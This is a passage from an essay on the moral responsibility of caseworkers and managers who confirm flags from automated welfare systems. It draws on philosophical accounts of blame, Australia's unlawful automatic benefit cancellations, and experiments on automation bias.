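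An agency with one indifferent caseworker may not have a serious problem. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka argues that agencies benefit from a mix of officials, some inclined to help claimants and others to enforce the rules, because they correct one another. Vredenburgh worries that AI makes an agency's moral dispositions too uniform. If the same system handles every case, or every caseworker defers to it, a claimant can no longer reach someone who would notice that her case is different.

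One reply is that this locates the discretion in the wrong place. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that algorithms exercise no discretion and that the danger is that automation can restrict people's discretion. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, similarly argue that when responsibility seems to vanish into an AI system, the cause is how people designed the organisation. On this view, the designers who chose the threshold have taken over the caseworkers' discretion, and calling the system an indifferent bureaucrat may distract people from asking what those designers cared about. Vredenburgh could accept this and still object to the uniformity, since a few designers make one choice for everybody.

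Uniformity also has advantages. When different caseworkers handle claims, whether a claimant gets a sympathetic hearing depends partly on who gets her file. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argues that responsible use of machine learning might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than current practice. An agency could also programme a system to send unusual cases to a person, which an indifferent caseworker might never do.

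The Dutch case gives some support to both sides. Officials and judges applied the all-or-nothing rule very uniformly for years, and the risk model had little to do with that, so an agency can become indifferent without AI. But some people in the service and the courts objected. Their objections failed because the people above them would not change course. A mix of moral outlooks protects claimants only if the officials who see the injustice have the power to act on it.

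## Knowing that one could decide otherwise

Even an official who thinks a decision is unjust may believe she has no choice about it. Gerard Blankestijn, the head of the Dutch benefits service, may have had more freedom under the court rulings than he realised. Some philosophers would count such ignorance as an excuse.

### Levy's condition and Sartorio's objection

Under Neil Levy's condition for blame, a person must have believed that she had alternatives and understood their significance. A caseworker who knows about the reject button but thinks it is only for correcting typing errors doesn't meet this condition, because she doesn't realise that she could use the button to spare somebody a false debt.

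Levy's condition concerns what people believe about their alternatives. An older principle holds that a person is responsible for an act only if he actually could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* illustrates the difference with Kurt, who takes John's lunch. It seems wrong to blame Kurt if he could not have avoided taking it. It also seems wrong to blame him if he reasonably mistook the lunch for his own, but then his excuse is ignorance rather than a lack of alternatives.

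*Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) retells Harry Frankfurt's 1969 counterexample to the older principle that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits, and will step in only if Jones is about to decide on something else. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems to be to blame if the act was wrong.

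Frankfurt's case is consistent with Levy's condition, because Jones doesn't know about Black's plan and believes he could refrain from killing Smith. Levy allows that the alternatives may not have to be real. In *Ignorance, alternative possibilities, and the epistemic conditions for responsibility*, Sartorio (2016) therefore changes the case. Jones now knows about Black's plan, and so knows that he will end up killing Smith whatever he decides. He gives this no thought and kills Smith because he hates him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sartorio thinks such a person can still be to blame, because the knowledge doesn't affect his deliberation.

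This seems right about Jones, but he has a motive of his own. Few caseworkers want to send false debts. If a caseworker believes she can't reject flags, that belief is probably why she doesn't think about whether to confirm them, so it interferes with her deliberation and Sartorio's objection doesn't apply.

### What an official may do and what she thinks she may do

A caseworker meets Levy's condition if she knows she may override the system and understands what an override would achieve. She can't then claim that she had no choice, though she can still argue that she had no time to check the flag or had good reason to trust it.

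If an official is allowed to override a flag but doesn't know it, Levy would not blame her directly for confirming a false one. She might be derivatively to blame if she ought to have asked. Even if she believed she couldn't override the flag, she may have known of other alternatives, such as telling her manager that it looked wrong.

A caseworker may also believe that she can override the software when she can't. Suppose a supervisor secretly reverses her decision whenever she rejects a flag. If she confirms a flag she knows is false, she is like Jones in Frankfurt's original case. Her confirmation sends the notice, and the supervisor never has to act. But if the software sends the notice before she confirms the flag, her confirmation doesn't cause it. She could be to blame for being willing to send a false demand, but not for the demand itself.

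### Australia's automatic cancellations

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows how officials can have discretion that their software leaves out. Under the framework, people who receive unemployment payments must search for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Those who repeatedly fail enter a "penalty zone". After a third failure in that zone without a reasonable excuse, they can lose four weeks' income and have to apply again.

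An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. The law used to require the official to cancel the payment if there was none. In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" cancel to "may" cancel, so an official who rejected a person's excuse also had to consider whether cancelling was the right response. For example, it might not be if the person missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

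The software did not change and still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without an excuse, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The Ombudsman found that the officials did not consider the new discretion either, and that the cancellations were unlawful. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 such decisions, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. Of those people, 46% were First Nations, compared with an average of 16% among users of the employment service.

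The Ombudsman did not report what each official believed, but many were probably unaware of the discretion. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which is responsible for the policy, told Services Australia during preparations that the change was meant to support existing processes and that the official guide would describe the same process as before. Levy's condition would excuse an official who relied on this guidance, and it is hard to find an earlier fault to blame her for. Even an official who had read the new law would have struggled to use the discretion, because the software had no step between rejecting an excuse and cancelling the payment.

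Some people had a better chance to notice the problem. Services Australia asked the department what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to meet, but raised no further concerns after the department reassured it. In September 2023, outside lawyers advising on another matter pointed out the problem. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July. From March at the latest, it knew that the cancellations were probably unlawful and that it could stop them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wrote that the department appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers instead of taking it on itself.

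The department later reviewed all the cases and decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if officials had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, about two-thirds, at an average of roughly A$1,440 each. So by the department's own assessment, most of these people lost their payments because officials did not consider an alternative that the law required them to consider. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the department's approach to compensation was unfair, partly because people had to supply old information to correct the government's mistake.

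In August 2026 the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that these cancellations would remain paused until the necessary safeguards were in place, probably in the first quarter of 2027. The government has promised to involve humans in key parts of the process and to use discretion properly where the law requires it. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says that two other parts of the framework resumed on 26 October 2026, including cancellations for people who don't reconnect with employment services within four weeks. Welfare groups had opposed the restart, as The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports.

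If the screen included a question about whether cancellation was appropriate, officials would at least see that they had a choice. They might not think about it, particularly if "yes" were already selected.

### How often officials override

The Australian software gave officials no chance to override a cancellation. Officials elsewhere had the chance but in several well-known cases seldom took it. The figures come from different years and describe very different decisions:

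- **Poland.** From 2014 job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, reported that staff changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.
- **Catalonia.** Prison staff use RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. In 2021 the newspaper La Vanguardia reported that staff departed from its result in 3.2% of assessments.
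- **Spain.** Police use VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 reported that officers kept the system's risk level in about 95% of cases.
- **Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.** Hotline staff use a risk score when they decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. In 2022 the Associated Press reported research by a Carnegie Mellon team, using data from 2016 to 2018, in which staff disagreed with the score about a third of the time.

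These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since agencies may have changed the software, the rules or the training.

A low override rate could mean that officials didn't know they could override, or that the system was usually right. If a share r of its recommendations is right, an official who never made a mistake would override a share 1 − r. RisCanvi's 3.2% would be ideal if about 97% of its results were right, but worrying if only 70% were. In the benefits example, where 25% of flags are right, a perfect caseworker would reject three flags in four. If caseworkers rejected only 3%, something would clearly be wrong, but the rate alone wouldn't show the cause.

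Officials might know about the reject button and still avoid it. Confirming a flag might take one click, while rejecting it takes a written justification and a conversation with a supervisor. If a caseworker avoids overrides because she fears her supervisor, she believes that she could decide otherwise. Any excuse she has is based on what she would face for rejecting the flag.

An agency could find out more by asking caseworkers what they think they are allowed to do, or by including a few flags it knows to be false. In Allegheny County, a technical fault provided something like the second test by showing staff some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. At least some of them evidently knew they could disagree and used other information to decide when to do so.

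### Measuring blame against an alternative

Knowing that an alternative exists matters more if the alternative would have prevented the harm at little cost. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) turn this idea into a number between 0 and 1. They first ask how much more likely the harm is under the act a person chose, a, than under some alternative, a′:

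δ = max(0, P(harm if a) − P(harm if a′))

They then reduce the result if the alternative would have cost more:

degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the cost of an act, which can include time, effort, distress or danger. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and a larger N makes cost count for less. The discount is for cases like this one: Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom's death was certain if Bob did nothing and avoidable if he acted, so δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

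Suppose a caseworker can either confirm a flag without reading the file or check the file by hand, and that a check catches 90% of false flags. The harm is a demand sent to someone who owes nothing. If 25% of flags are right, as in the earlier calculation, the probability of this harm is 0.75 if she confirms and 0.075 if she checks, so checking lowers it by about 0.68. If she believes that 95% of flags are right, she will put the probabilities at 0.05 and 0.005, and think that checking lowers the risk by only 0.045.

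If checking takes half an hour longer than confirming and N is two hours, the degree falls from 0.68 to about 0.51; if N is one hour, it falls to 0.34. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective. The time needed also depends on whether one considers a single file or the whole day. Spending an extra half hour on each of forty flags would take twenty hours, so she can check any one of them but not all. For the whole queue, her real alternatives are to check some files and leave the rest undecided, or to tell her manager that the target is impossible.

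The caseworker could also reject every flag unread. No claimant would then get a false demand, and rejecting takes no longer than confirming. Since the definition uses the alternative that gives the highest value, her degree of blameworthiness for confirming is strictly 0.75, not 0.68. The measure covers only one harm at a time, so this result is not a reason to reject everything. If she did, she would have a separate degree of blameworthiness for letting real overpayments through. Similarly, somebody who diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five is fully blameworthy for the one death on this measure, although most people think he acted reasonably.

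Deciding what the caseworker should have done requires weighing the two harms. By the threshold formula in the last section, confirming a flag that is 25% likely to be right is better than rejecting it only if missing an overpayment is more than three times as bad as making a false demand. Checking by hand avoids most of both harms, so it is the natural alternative to compare.

### Whose probabilities to use

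The caseworker's degree of blameworthiness is fifteen times higher when calculated with the true share of correct flags than with what she believes that share to be. The formula doesn't determine which to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave that choice to whoever applies it, but they argue that the person's own belief is sometimes the wrong one. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely think that an accident is unlikely. A doctor who was too lazy to read a warning he had been sent may believe a drug is harmless and prescribe it to a patient with a heart condition, who dies from it. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have used if he had read the warning.

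If the agency explained the 25% figure in training and the caseworker skipped it, she is like the doctor, and 0.68 seems the fairer number. If the agency only told her that the system was accurate, she had no warning to read. A careful person in her position might have had doubts, but would be unlikely to guess 25%. Perhaps they would have guessed that 80% of flags were right, which gives a difference of 0.18. It is fair to use the true figure for the manager's decision to let caseworkers confirm flags without reading them, because she had access to the test results and the authority to ask for more.

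A drawback of using the belief a person ought to have had is that it combines the doctor's earlier laziness and his later prescription into one number, as if he had prescribed the drug knowing the risk. To keep direct and derivative blame apart, one could use the doctor's actual belief when judging the prescription, and judge his failure to read the warning separately.

A caseworker's beliefs about her alternatives are harder to fit into the formula, because it compares her act with everything she could have done, whether or not she knew she could do it. The formula would give Levy's result only if it left out any alternative she was unaware of. If she knows about the reject button but thinks it has no effect, she assigns the harm the same probability whichever button she presses, so δ is zero. If she thinks pressing it will get her into trouble, this increases the cost of the alternative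 and only partly reduces her blame.

### When the notice would go out anyway

Surprisingly, a caseworker who knows that she can't prevent the harm isn't blameworthy at all under this measure. Suppose her supervisor openly confirms every flag she rejects. A claimant who owes nothing will then get a demand whatever she does. The difference is zero, and so is her degree of blameworthiness for confirming the flag.

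According to Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), Braham and van Hees's *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012) holds a person responsible for an outcome if her act caused it and she believed that some alternative would have been less likely to cause it. By rejecting the flag, the caseworker could have ensured that the supervisor, rather than she, caused the false demand. On this view, she is therefore responsible for the demand if she confirms the flag.

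Beckers thinks each approach misses something. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure would clear every member of a firing squad in which each is certain that the others will shoot, and Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible. Against Braham and van Hees's view, Beckers describes a bomb with two switches, each controlled by a different assassin. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on his switch and set off the bomb. He turns on his own, which makes the explosion certain. Because of the bomb's wiring, his act causes the explosion only if the first switch stays off, which he thinks 40% likely. If he had left his switch off, this would have helped to trigger one of the detonators whenever the first assassin acted, so he would have had a 60% chance of being a cause. Braham and van Hees's view clears him because turning on his switch made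 him less likely to be a cause, even though it made the explosion certain.

Beckers therefore considers the chance of the harm first and the chance of causing it second. A person who causes a harm is responsible if she believed that an alternative would have made the harm less likely. If no alternative would have done so, she is still responsible if one would have made her less likely to cause the harm without making it more likely to happen. In the ordinary benefits case, where nobody reverses a rejection, all three approaches count against the caseworker who confirms flags unread. They differ when the supervisor reverses every rejection. Beckers also proposes a degree of responsibility, in which α is the weight given to the chance of causing the harm. If the caseworker knows that 25% of flags are right, her degree of responsibility for a false demand in the supervisor case is 0.75α, while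 Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives zero. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, since Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame and necessary for it.

Beckers's definition also suggests a compromise between Levy and Sartorio. It requires people to believe that they could have avoided responsibility for the harm, but not that they could have prevented it. Jones, who knows about Black, can't save Smith, but he can refuse to kill Smith, so that Black has to force him. On this view Jones is responsible, as Sartorio thinks, though he still has to be aware of some alternative, as Levy thinks.

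A caseworker who refuses to confirm a flag can help the claimant even if her supervisor will confirm it anyway. If she writes "no overpayment found" on the file, the claimant can use that note as evidence in an appeal. The demand may still go out, but the claimant is less likely to end up paying money she doesn't owe. If the harm is that payment rather than the demand itself, a caseworker who simply confirmed the flag would bear some blame even under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure.

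## Whether the knowledge must be in mind at the time

A caseworker may know that most flags are wrong, and that she is allowed to reject them, without thinking of either when she confirms one. Suppose her agency used to send her 40 flags a day and now sends 200, which leaves her 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. She learned in training that only a quarter of the flags are right, and she kept this in mind all morning. By the 200th flag she is thinking only about finishing. She confirms it, although a payslip on the second page of the file shows that the claimant owes nothing.

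She knew the error rate but did not think of it, and she never noticed the payslip. Philosophers disagree about whether she can be directly to blame despite either failure.

### Conscious and stored beliefs

Michael Zimmerman thinks a belief counts toward blame only if the person is conscious of it when she acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a person who isn't thinking of a belief can't intend to heed or ignore it. So she can't deliberately act on it or despite it, and it plays no part in her reasons. But she is to blame for an act only if her belief that it is wrong plays some part in her reasons for doing it. Rosen agrees that the belief must be conscious, and so did Neil Levy in 2011.

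Rik Peels and Kevin Timpe think a stored belief can be enough for responsibility, and Levy later came to agree. They think beliefs can play a part in people's reasons without being conscious. Someone may go to the park thinking only that she needs a break, but she also goes because she believes the park is pleasant and her friends are often there. Similarly, while John plans to hurt Mary, he may be thinking only about how to avoid getting caught, but he still believes that hurting her is wrong and goes ahead despite that belief.

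Zimmerman's view also seems to make blame too easy to escape, since a person could avoid it by not thinking about whether her act is wrong. And it does not easily account for blame for forgetting. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds him the wrong food seems to be to blame unless she has some further excuse.

However, the babysitter differs from John, who has to overcome or push aside his belief that he is doing wrong. Her knowledge of the allergy had no effect on what she did, and she fed the child as a stranger would have. The caseworker is like the babysitter, because at the 200th flag she behaves like somebody who never had the training. If a stored belief must play a part in the decision for her to be responsible, she has the same excuse as on Zimmerman's view. If merely having the belief is enough, it is hard to see why she should be more responsible than a colleague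 who never learned the error rate but could have read it on the wall.

### The dog in the hot car

George Sher, Randolph Clarke and Fernando Rudy-Hiller accept that the colleague can be directly to blame too. On their view, a person meets the epistemic condition if she was aware of the relevant facts, or if she should and could have been, given her evidence, her abilities and her opportunity to use them.

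Sher's main example is Alessandra, who drives to her children's school on a hot day and leaves the family dog in the van. Picking up the children has never taken long, but this time she has to spend hours sorting out a muddle over misbehaviour and punishment. She forgets the dog, which is unconscious when she returns. Alessandra seems to be to blame, even though she didn't know she was neglecting the dog and didn't lack concern for it. She had also done nothing wrong earlier, since leaving a dog for a couple of minutes is harmless and she couldn't have predicted the delay.

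Levy and Matthew Talbert distrust this reaction. They think people see the terrible result, wrongly infer that Alessandra didn't care, and blame her for that. Samuel Murray and colleagues found evidence against this in 2019. People's judgments about whether a forgetful person was responsible depended mainly on whether she had had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much she cared.

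The main objection to the view is that people can't directly control what they become aware of. The caseworker can decide to open the second page, but she can't decide to notice the payslip. She also can't decide to remember the error rate, because she would already have to be thinking of it to make that decision. If people are to blame only for what they control, blaming her for either failure seems unfair.

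Sher responds by dropping the requirement of control. He thinks it is enough that the failure came from the person's own psychological make-up, in Alessandra's case from her devotion to her children and her anxiety about conflict. This seems too broad, because Sher counts the speed and accuracy of a person's thinking as part of her make-up. A caseworker who misses a payslip because she reads slowly would therefore meet his condition, but slow reading is a weak reason to blame anyone.

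Clarke accepts that responsibility requires control but denies that people have a moral duty to notice things. He thinks standards of awareness only determine whether a lapse is faulty, and that a person can be to blame for a wrong act that results from faulty ignorance even if she isn't to blame for the ignorance. Rudy-Hiller thinks people have the relevant kind of control over what they notice and remember if they have the ability to notice and remember it and nothing significant interferes. Murray thinks the ability to stay vigilant gives people direct control over how aware they are. Levy objects that whether such abilities work on a particular occasion depends partly on luck, and nobody can reasonably expect a person to be lucky.

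Murray's reply fits office work best. A lifeguard can't decide to notice a drowning swimmer, but she can decide to keep scanning the water, and if she does she will notice most swimmers in trouble. Employers can find out how long she can keep scanning.

### The 200th flag

On Zimmerman's view, the caseworker isn't directly to blame for the last false demand of the day. She might be derivatively to blame if she realised at the 150th flag that she had stopped reading properly but carried on.

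If stored beliefs are enough, she may be directly to blame for taking a risk, because she knew that confirming a flag without reading properly would probably affect someone who owed nothing. But she had no belief of any kind about the payslip, so she didn't know that this claimant owed nothing. She could be directly to blame for missing the payslip only on the third view, and only if she could have noticed it.

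For Sher, whether the official could have noticed the mistake depends on whether she would have noticed it in a suitable range of similar situations, while Clarke and Rudy-Hiller look at how she has done in the past. Suppose she catches 90% of the false flags among the first fifty of the day and 30% among the last fifty. If the 200th file is compared with all her files, she could easily have noticed the mistake, but she usually misses mistakes in files at that hour. It seems fairer to use the late files, since tiredness is a significant obstacle. But a low rate late in the day might also mean that she stops caring near the end of the queue. The agency could test this by giving her fewer flags for a few weeks and checking whether the rate recovers.

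An influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey explained over-reliance on automation largely by how people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the review as saying that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. This fits the caseworker, who has to divide her attention between the file and her queue.

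A time limit may make errors from bad advice larger, even if it does not make them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to drop a correct judgement about whether the share was above or below 25%. Time pressure did not change this rate, but it seemed to push the estimates in those cases further from the truth. There were too few cases to establish this. The 560 assessments include some where the system was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must be higher than 7%.

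The way a screen presents a prediction can also affect how carefully a caseworker checks the file. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts online put in less effort when an AI prediction looked confident. A flag that says "98% certain" may therefore make the caseworker less likely to reach the second page. An agency could show her the payslips first and reveal the flag only after she has recorded her own view.

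It could also print the error rate beside the confirm button. If she read it each time, her belief would be conscious and could meet even Zimmerman's condition. But people soon stop reading a message they see 200 times a day.

### Experiments on following advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available signs that it is wrong. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments that tested whether public decision-makers have this bias. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

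In the second experiment, with 904 people, the researchers got the same result but also found what they call selective adherence, meaning that people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This happened whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither bias. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparable group of officials from before the scandal.

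A more recent experiment with teachers did find that an AI label matters, but only for one kind of mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers also got a list showing which of the five answers were right. For some teachers the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the 5 was too lenient.

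When the mark was too harsh and came from a colleague, the teachers' own marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair one. With the AI label, the gap was 0.3 points (22%) larger after adjusting for differences between the teachers, though the raw averages differed by only 0.2 points. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The extra deference to harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

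This result is the more worrying one for a benefits agency because a false flag is also a harsh mistake. But most of the error had nothing to do with AI. The teachers could have worked out the fair mark by counting, yet they still missed it by more than a point when they thought a colleague had suggested the 5. An agency that replaced its software with a human adviser might prevent only a small part of the problem.

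Other experiments find that people more often make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets' training may have made them less credulous, but they differ from the public in many other ways. They also seemed no readier than the public to accept correct advice.

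*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists who had AI predictions with radiologists who had none. The predictions didn't improve performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. Patient information that the AI lacked did help them.

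Research on algorithm aversion, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reviews, may explain some of this reluctance. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often discount its later forecasts, even when it still does better than the available human. A caseworker who learns which of her flags were false might also become more sceptical, which would be an improvement where three flags in four are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions, so no single percentage applies to all caseworkers.

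### Feeling responsible

Working with AI may also affect how responsible people feel. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* uses the philosopher Hans Jonas's distinction between being legally or morally responsible and having a sense of responsibility, which means being ready to think about what one's acts may do to others. A caseworker could be fully to blame for a false demand and still feel that it had little to do with her.

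Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an online artificial partner*, ran two online experiments, the second with 102 people, in which participants did a task alone or with a virtual partner called Bobby. Participants felt less in control with Bobby, but they also perceived less time between their action and its result (PsyPost, *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*), which psychologists treat as a sign of a stronger unconscious sense of having caused something. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) found a similar split among military cadets who played drone operators. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI system, whether it was aggressive or cautious, but the measure of their unconscious sense of having caused the result rose when the decision was morally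 difficult.

The number of available choices also seems to affect how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions, but for some people the system had greyed out two, four or five of them as unsafe. They could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the last emergency the drone crashed whatever they chose. People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The number of options also affected how much people thought they knew and how far they thought they had caused the crash.

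The people with one option also made the best decisions in the earlier emergencies, because the system always left the correct action available. Human confirmation adds little when an agency's software is that good. But if the software is wrong three times in four, a screen with one working button would make caseworkers feel less responsible when the agency most needs them to object.

One set of experiments seems to contradict these findings. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine that a two-member team at a bank had made a harmful mistake over a loan, and that nobody knew which member was at fault. In the first experiment, 302 people imagined being one of the two. They gave themselves 48 points of responsibility out of 100 if their teammate was an AI system and 41 if it was a person. In two later experiments,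 the difference was about ten points. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, and the participants imagined a mistake rather than making one.

The results can all be true because they involve different comparisons. Le and colleagues compared working with a virtual partner to working alone, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate to a human one. Perhaps any partner makes people feel less responsible, but an AI has a smaller effect than a colleague, who can more easily share the blame. If so, a caseworker who moves from deciding alone to confirming flags would feel less responsible, while one who used to decide with a colleague might feel more responsible. Yet people may like handing decisions to a machine. Hüholt (2026) found that people were more willing to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to a human.

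A weaker sense of responsibility may also make people less careful. According to *Rethinking personhood and agency*, people who feel less responsible for an outcome are often more willing to tolerate harm. But making them feel responsible may not be enough to make them attentive. In a study of self-driving cars described in MIT Sloan Management Review, people generally accepted responsibility for the vehicle, but those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the road to take over. Telling a caseworker that the decision is hers may likewise do little to make her open the second page.

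### Whether a common bias excuses

If automation bias is widespread, a caseworker might say that almost anybody would have done the same. This is a good excuse only if almost anybody in her position would have been unable to do better. Most drivers sometimes break the speed limit, for example, but that doesn't excuse them, because nearly all of them could slow down.

The experiments don't suggest that the bias is irresistible, since people often rejected wrong advice and some rejected good advice too. But none tested how people respond to a 200th flag, and even a small chance of a slip on each file can make at least one slip nearly inevitable over a day. If 150 of the 200 flags are false and the caseworker wrongly confirms just 4% of them, she sends six people demands for money they don't owe. It may be reasonable to expect her to catch any one of those mistakes, but it is hardly reasonable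 to expect her never to slip across 150 false flags.

A warning can't make a caseworker notice everything, but it can give her reason to take precautions. Nearly everyone gets drowsy on a long drive at night, and trying harder won't keep a driver awake indefinitely. A driver who knows this and doesn't stop is easier to blame if she crashes, because she had reason to expect it. Similarly, a caseworker who knows that she tends to accept flags late in the day can look at the payslips before the flag, leave difficult files for the morning, or tell her manager that she has stopped reading properly.

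She has to be able to take these precautions. If the screen always shows the flag first and the agency disciplines anyone who leaves files unfinished, the warning gives her knowledge she can't use. She might still be to blame for not complaining, but it would be unfair to hold her handling of the files to a higher standard than before the warning. The agency would have a signed training record to produce when something went wrong, but the claimant would be no better protected.

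A warning is also more useful when it is specific. A caseworker who reads that "three flags in four are wrong, mostly because of payments of arrears" knows what to look for, whereas she would learn almost nothing from "the system can make mistakes". In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people made fairer predictions once they knew which universities stood in for gender. The participants were not working through a long queue, so it is less clear how long the effect of such a warning would last in an office.

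Selective adherence is harder for a caseworker to guard against, even after a warning. She may have a respectable reason for confirming the flag in each file, and the bias would show only in a comparison across files, for example if she confirmed 60% of the false flags on claimants with foreign names and 40% of those on other claimants. Her manager can make that comparison if the agency records the decisions and later checks which flags were false.

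The manager also sets the quota of flags, usually without having just worked through an exhausting queue. If she has just read that tired people miss mistakes and still sets the quota at 200, she has the danger in mind as she decides. Provided she also realises that it is wrong to expose claimants to that danger, even Zimmerman could hold her directly to blame for the quota.

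## When ignorance is no excuse

A manager who knows that tired caseworkers miss mistakes, and sets the quota at 200 flags anyway, can't plead ignorance. Many officials who approve a harmful system can plead it, and whether the plea succeeds depends partly on how they came to be ignorant. In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith used the term "benighting act" for an earlier act or omission that leaves a person without a true belief she needs later. John performed a benighting act if he threw away the treadmill's instruction booklet unread. A manager performs one if she approves a benefits system without asking for its test results, and so doesn't know, when the notices go out, that three flags in four are wrong.

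People aren't always to blame for the act or omission that left them ignorant. The manager may have had good reason to think that a colleague had already read the results. Whether she is to blame for the notices depends on whether she was to blame for not asking.

### The regress argument

Michael Zimmerman in 1997 and Gideon Rosen in 2004 argued that this way of tracing blame leads much further back than people expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

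1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. People can't simply decide what to believe. So she is to blame for her ignorance only if it resulted from something she could directly control, a benighting act, and she is to blame for that act.
3. The conditions for blaming her for the benighting act are the same as for any other act. She must have known at the time that it was wrong, or else be to blame for not knowing.
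4. If she didn't know, that ignorance must come from a still earlier benighting act, and the same conditions apply again.
5. The search therefore ends in blame only if it reaches something she did while believing that, all things considered, she should not do it.

Philosophers call an act akratic when a person does it against their own better judgment. Rosen concludes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act", and that all other blame derives from such an act.

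Suppose the manager never asked for the test results because she thought the supplier's certificate covered accuracy. She thought so because she had only glanced at it, taking it for routine among the dozens of papers she had to approve. She never decided against looking into the matter while believing that she should. If that is the whole story, Zimmerman and Rosen would not blame her for any of it, including the 490 wrongful notices.

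Stories like this are common, so if the argument is right, much everyday blame may be unjustified. Zimmerman suspects that ignorant wrongdoing rarely begins with a knowing wrong, and Rosen adds that it is very hard to tell when it does. Rosen also applies the argument to people who know that an act is morally wrong but think self-interest sometimes outweighs morality. On this view, an official who approved a bad system to protect her career could have an excuse if she sincerely thought this was justified. Most philosophers take such results as a sign that one of the argument's steps is false.

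### Whether a vice is enough

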